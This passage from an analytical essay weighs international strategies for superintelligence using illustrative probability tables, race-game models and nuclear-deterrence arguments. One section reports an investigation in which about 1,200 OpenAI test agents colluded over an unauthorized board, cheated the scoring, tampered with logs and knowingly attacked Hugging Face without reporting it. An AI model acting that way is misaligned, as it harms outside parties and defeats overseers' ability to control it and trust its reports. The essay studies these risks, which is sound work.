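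Governments may still need this power, because withdrawing a dangerous model quickly could prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that criticized the order, accepts temporary restrictions but wants Congress to require the government to disclose them and to let courts review them. It warns that under the present system a president could secretly give only his own party early access to the best AI before an election. Davidson and colleagues fear this kind of exclusive access on a larger scale.

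These reforms would mainly help Americans. In August the administration finished its framework for vetting new models but refused to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What dependent countries can do

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to the rest of the world as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American models. In India, Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treated the affair as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on.

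Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the World Economic Forum in January that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger country has to accept what it is offered. He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

The June order could not have switched off an open-weight model that a country was running on its own chips. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If a few months' lead became decisive, as Aschenbrenner expects, the winner could still overpower the country's army, even though the country's hospitals could keep using their AI.

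Countries that make something the leader needs can bargain for more protection. Aschenbrenner wants Japan and South Korea in the coalition because of their place in the chip supply chain. They could demand a share of control in return, but only while the leader still needs them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for sharing control. The kill switches and divided model weights in MacAskill's version would let the founding countries enforce their share of control without going to court. India and other outsiders would have to rely on the members' promise to respect their sovereignty.

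## Do the strategies disagree about values or about probabilities?

Tegmark and Amodei may disagree mainly about whether people can control a superintelligence, not about how bad each outcome would be. Amadori and colleagues found the same split in experts' public statements. Those who expect one country to dominate the rest and those who expect extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but not about whether its operators could control it.

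RAND saw something similar in exercises about how the US government should respond to an imaginary AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. But the exercises don't show whether the belief came before the preference. A person who already likes bold action may find it easy to believe in a first-mover advantage.

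### The strategies side by side

An asterisk marks a figure that depends on invented probabilities, which none of the authors gave. The last column names a belief that the author would have to hold to make the recommendation. If that belief is false, the recommendation should change.

| Strategy | View of the risks | What it implies about the weights | Belief it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente (Amodei) | China may take a commanding lead if it gets enough chips. Loss of control is a serious danger, and a lead gives time to reduce it. He gives no figure for war. | An upper limit on d_f, which rises with d_r | The leader can slow down and stay ahead |
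| American lead (Aschenbrenner) | China could win. A close race risks war and loss of control, and a long lead makes both less likely. | An upper limit on d_f. Racing even when the race is close needs a d_r of at least 0.45* | Superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power |
| Sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A race risks war and loss of control. Threats can stop a rival from winning. | No useful limit | Rivals can detect and disable a project in time |
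| Protected data centres (Mazarr) | Threats of sabotage make war more likely. Nobody is likely to gain sudden supremacy. | d_r below 2.5* | Superintelligence will arrive gradually |
| Halt (MIRI) | Humanity loses control by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon. War is less likely than in a race. | The enforcers' power and the delay are together less than 0.7* as bad as a catastrophe | Nobody will soon be able to control superintelligence |
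| Plan A (Kokotajlo's group) | A slower pace makes loss of control less likely. A rival might cheat and win. | d_r below 1.5* | Inspectors would find a large secret project |
| Joint project (MacAskill) | One country would otherwise decide everything. Sharing control may raise or lower the risk of losing it. | d_f at least 0.04* if the joint project is riskier, otherwise no limit | The other founders could stop Washington from seizing the project |
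| Dispersal (Buterin) | A monopoly is dangerous, and defenders will have advanced AI too. | Domination is at least 0.1* as bad as a catastrophe | Defence can keep up with attack |

These limits are loose enough that someone with a d_f of 0.15 and a d_r of 0.6 could support any of the eight strategies, given suitable beliefs. The recommendations therefore don't show whether the authors have different values. Buterin may well mind domination much more than Aschenbrenner does.

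### One set of beliefs for every strategy

Suppose all the strategists held the same beliefs. Every number here is invented:

- A contest for supremacy, a campaign of sabotage or an armed balance starts a catastrophic war 10% of the time.
- People lose control of a superintelligence 30% of the time if they build it in a hurry, and 10% of the time if they build it carefully.
- If everyone else holds back, there is a 30% chance that a rival hurriedly builds one anyway.
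- The favoured side wins a race 90% of the time, and whoever wins and keeps control gains a decisive advantage.

Seeking a lead, as the entente and Aschenbrenner's plan do, is then a hurried contest, and a joint project without China is a careful one. Sabotage and a halt both prevent superintelligence unless a rival builds it anyway, but only sabotage risks war. Dispersal produces many hurried projects, none far enough ahead to dominate the others, and Mazarr expects roughly the same outcome. Plan A starts as a halt and ends as a careful joint project.

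| | Catastrophe | Friendly domination | Rival domination | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 37% | 57% | 6% | 0% |
| Joint project | 19% | 73% | 8% | 0% |
| Sabotage | 18% | 0% | 19% | 63% |
| Halt | 9% | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| Dispersal | 37% | 0% | 0% | 63% |

Anyone with these beliefs and a d_r below about three quarters should choose the halt, however little they mind friendly domination. People with a higher d_r might choose the joint project or dispersal. But no pair of weights makes the lead or sabotage the best choice, so supporters of those two strategies must hold different beliefs.

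The next table shows the effect of changing one belief or weight at a time. The weights start at 0.15 for d_f and 0.6 for d_r. Each figure is an expected loss, on a scale where certain catastrophe is 100.

| What changes | Lead | Joint project | Sabotage | Halt | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 37 |
| War never happens | 44 | 28 | 22 | 22 | 30 |
| Loss of control is a tenth as likely | 30 | 28 | 27 | 18 | 13 |
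| A rival is 90% likely to build anyway | 49 | 35 | 68 | 65 | 37 |
| The leader is as careful as a joint project | 35 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 37 |
| Nobody can gain a decisive advantage | 37 | 19 | 18 | 9 | 37 |
| d_f falls to 0 | 41 | 24 | 29 | 22 | 37 |
| d_r rises to 1 | 52 | 38 | 37 | 30 | 37 |

The ranking depends most on how likely a rival is believed to be to build anyway. The halt stops ranking first once that probability rises from 30% to about 48%, and at 90% it ranks below racing. The value of d_r would have to rise from 0.6 to more than 1.3 to move the halt out of first place.

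A lead ties with the joint project for first place only if we change two beliefs together and assume that the rival will almost certainly build anyway and that the leader will be careful. Amodei and Aschenbrenner lean towards the first belief and hope the second is true.

The test favours the halt by leaving out the power of a treaty's enforcers and the benefits of AI. It also favours dispersal by assuming that nobody would dominate. Different starting numbers could change which strategy wins, but the two beliefs that support a lead would still need evidence.

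### Would China hold back?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He found little sign of such a race in China's public statements, investment or use of resources. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies still published many of their best models, conditions unlike the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

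Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, but expects Beijing to follow American progress closely. Those doubts could disappear quickly if American models kept improving. Most of this evidence dates from 2025, and a secret government project would leave few public traces.

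Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Beijing has no plan to race for supremacy, Chinese companies could keep improving their models to make money, and a halt would require the government to restrain them. His evidence is therefore a better reason to oppose an American crash programme, which might provoke a Chinese one, than to expect China to sign a treaty.

The size of the American lead is also uncertain. MIRI's researchers put it at about six months in 2025. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario is only a goal for 2028.

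A lead in months is hard to convert into a lead in power. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's early estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to slightly less than one doubling. If progress has accelerated, as Amodei reports, the same lead amounts to more.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15, and the rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's model. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two to three on a five-level scale, where only level five would keep out a determined major power.

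### Does racing make AI less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners.

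Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more open race might be safer. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she says the most dangerous period is when states are unsure what their rivals can do. Openness may make a war through misunderstanding less likely, but it may also make an accident more likely, which complicates her argument. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that the speed of the race is itself the danger.

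RAND's model, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), looks at why countries would race at all. Two countries each choose either a normal pace or a faster one with fewer precautions. The first to build AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives B. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one speeds up, the cautious one still has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than a half. Speeding up alone is worthwhile if:

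> (0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that a country gains 2 by speeding up alone. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If c is 3, they are in a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, so each needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

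Values enter this model through A − B. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so the loser still benefits from AGI. A government that expects the winner to dominate it might put B at −10. It would then gain 5 by speeding up alone, and even a c of 3 would leave it in a prisoner's dilemma. A high d_r can therefore make trust insufficient where it would otherwise have been enough.

The model also assumes that a country adds no danger by joining a race, because c is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that might be wrong. If a second racer does add danger, a country may do better to hold back even when its rival doesn't.

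In a version of the model with repeated rounds, countries that hold back get steady benefits from ordinary AI, and if one cheats, the others can punish it by speeding up too. This makes cooperation easiest to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. That condition is harder to meet in late 2026 than it was when RAND published the model. A newer RAND model, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds shared risks that accumulate over time, which could create conditions for cooperation.

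Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma step by step. At first, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the 2 to 1 to account for the dangers of a race, and the 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

Racing is now only as good as restraint if the rival holds back, but it is better if the rival races, so on these numbers a country unsure what its rival will do should still race. Their argument therefore also needs the claims that restraint makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings further benefits. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. Including it would strengthen their case if a country's own restraint makes extinction less likely.

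All these models work out what follows from assumptions about the danger of hurrying. None of them measures that danger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best recent evidence about control comes from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

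OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says they found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating and tried to tamper with its logs.

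The agents often knew that attacking a real company was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. Another refused, for ethical reasons, to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems but kept using the access it had stolen. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

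The Hugging Face attack shows that a large group of agents can knowingly break rules together without their developer's permission. It is weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control, because the agents were trying to pass a test, people regained control, and a system that can break into a company may still be far from able to overpower a government. But a more capable group might be harder to stop. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

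People can accept all of this and still disagree about racing. A supporter of a halt may conclude from the attack that nobody should build stronger AI, while Amodei used it to argue for slowing down while keeping a protected lead. The choice between racing and holding back depends on how much danger a race adds. This one incident provides little evidence about that, because OpenAI's agents might have behaved the same way if China had no AI industry.

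### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any country attack a well-armed nuclear power safely. The attacker would need either to destroy every weapon the enemy could use to retaliate or to have a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads and hit them all at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys, choose its movements by tossing coins, or keep its missile submarines in a large lake.

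A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a country can deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon suggests that states might smuggle small weapons into an enemy's territory in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard for the United States to invade or coerce it, and would still do so if America grew richer and built better conventional weapons.

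Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological weapons turned out to be real. Fearon admits that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat his argument, though he considers it fanciful. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents. His chapter therefore applies to domination by states but hardly at all to loss of control.

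If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would still hold, the United States and China have much less reason to race, because neither could dominate the other. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and he expects AI to make conventional forces more effective. An AI leader that could not coerce China might still coerce Brazil, so people in weaker countries could still object to the risk of domination.

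Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that nuclear deterrence also may not prevent a war if leaders wrongly believe that a rival is about to disarm them. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They also thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is a problem for strategies that seek a lead, because the winner might start a war to keep it. Katzke and Futerman, like the supporters of MAIM, worry more about an attack by the side that is falling behind.

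"Unlikely" also covers a range of probabilities. A 3% chance of nuclear war is low in absolute terms but would still be enough to affect the choice between two similar strategies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees another difficulty in RAND's work. He points out in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, while keeping them ignorant seems indefensible.

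### Three risks and a "healthy lead"

Rendall and colleagues combine these concerns into a case against racing. Earlier arms races also carried the dangers of losing and of starting a war, but loss of control is a new danger, and it threatens the winner as much as the loser. Competition makes it worse by taking time and money from safety research and by discouraging rivals from working together. They conclude that Washington should put safety first and avoid provoking Beijing into a race it does not yet seem to have joined.

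They also recommend that any country that learns how to control a superintelligence share its methods with the others, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of one. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with Moscow about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

The best reply from supporters of a lead is that somebody may build superintelligence whatever the US government does, so it is better to have what Aschenbrenner calls "a healthy lead" and use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues themselves worry that the least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone. If so, supporters can argue that the most cautious developer should stay ahead.

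They reply that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn of a Chinese attack and an American dictatorship. They add that the US government would have to want to use its lead to improve safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

The last reply is the most damaging, because in the test above a lead is best only if the leader is careful. But it applies to a particular government, and a later one might behave differently. Rendall and colleagues' argument has a weakness too, because American restraint achieves little if Chinese companies are only months behind and China doesn't restrain them. Sharing safety methods avoids this problem, and a country can do it even while trying to stay ahead.

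### What evidence could settle

Governments could test some of these beliefs fairly soon. The United States and China could each try to find computing sites that the other had deliberately hidden, which would show whether inspectors are likely to catch cheating. If American companies agreed to slow down while they were ahead, and did so, the claim that a lead improves safety would be much more credible. Regular comparisons of American and Chinese models would give a better estimate of how much lead the companies could give up.

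Evidence about control will be harder to interpret. Methods that work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody can have decisive evidence until sufficiently capable systems exist. By then it may be too late to act on that evidence. Nobody can safely test whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, and decades without a war would not show that the risk had been small.

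Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Suppose the evidence showed that a rival was 90% likely to build superintelligence whatever anyone else did, and the other numbers in the test stayed the same. With a d_f of 0.15, the lead would then be better than the halt only for people whose d_r was above about a third. No inspection or experiment could settle whether d_r should be above that threshold, or how much weight an American government should give to the freedom of people who cannot vote for it.
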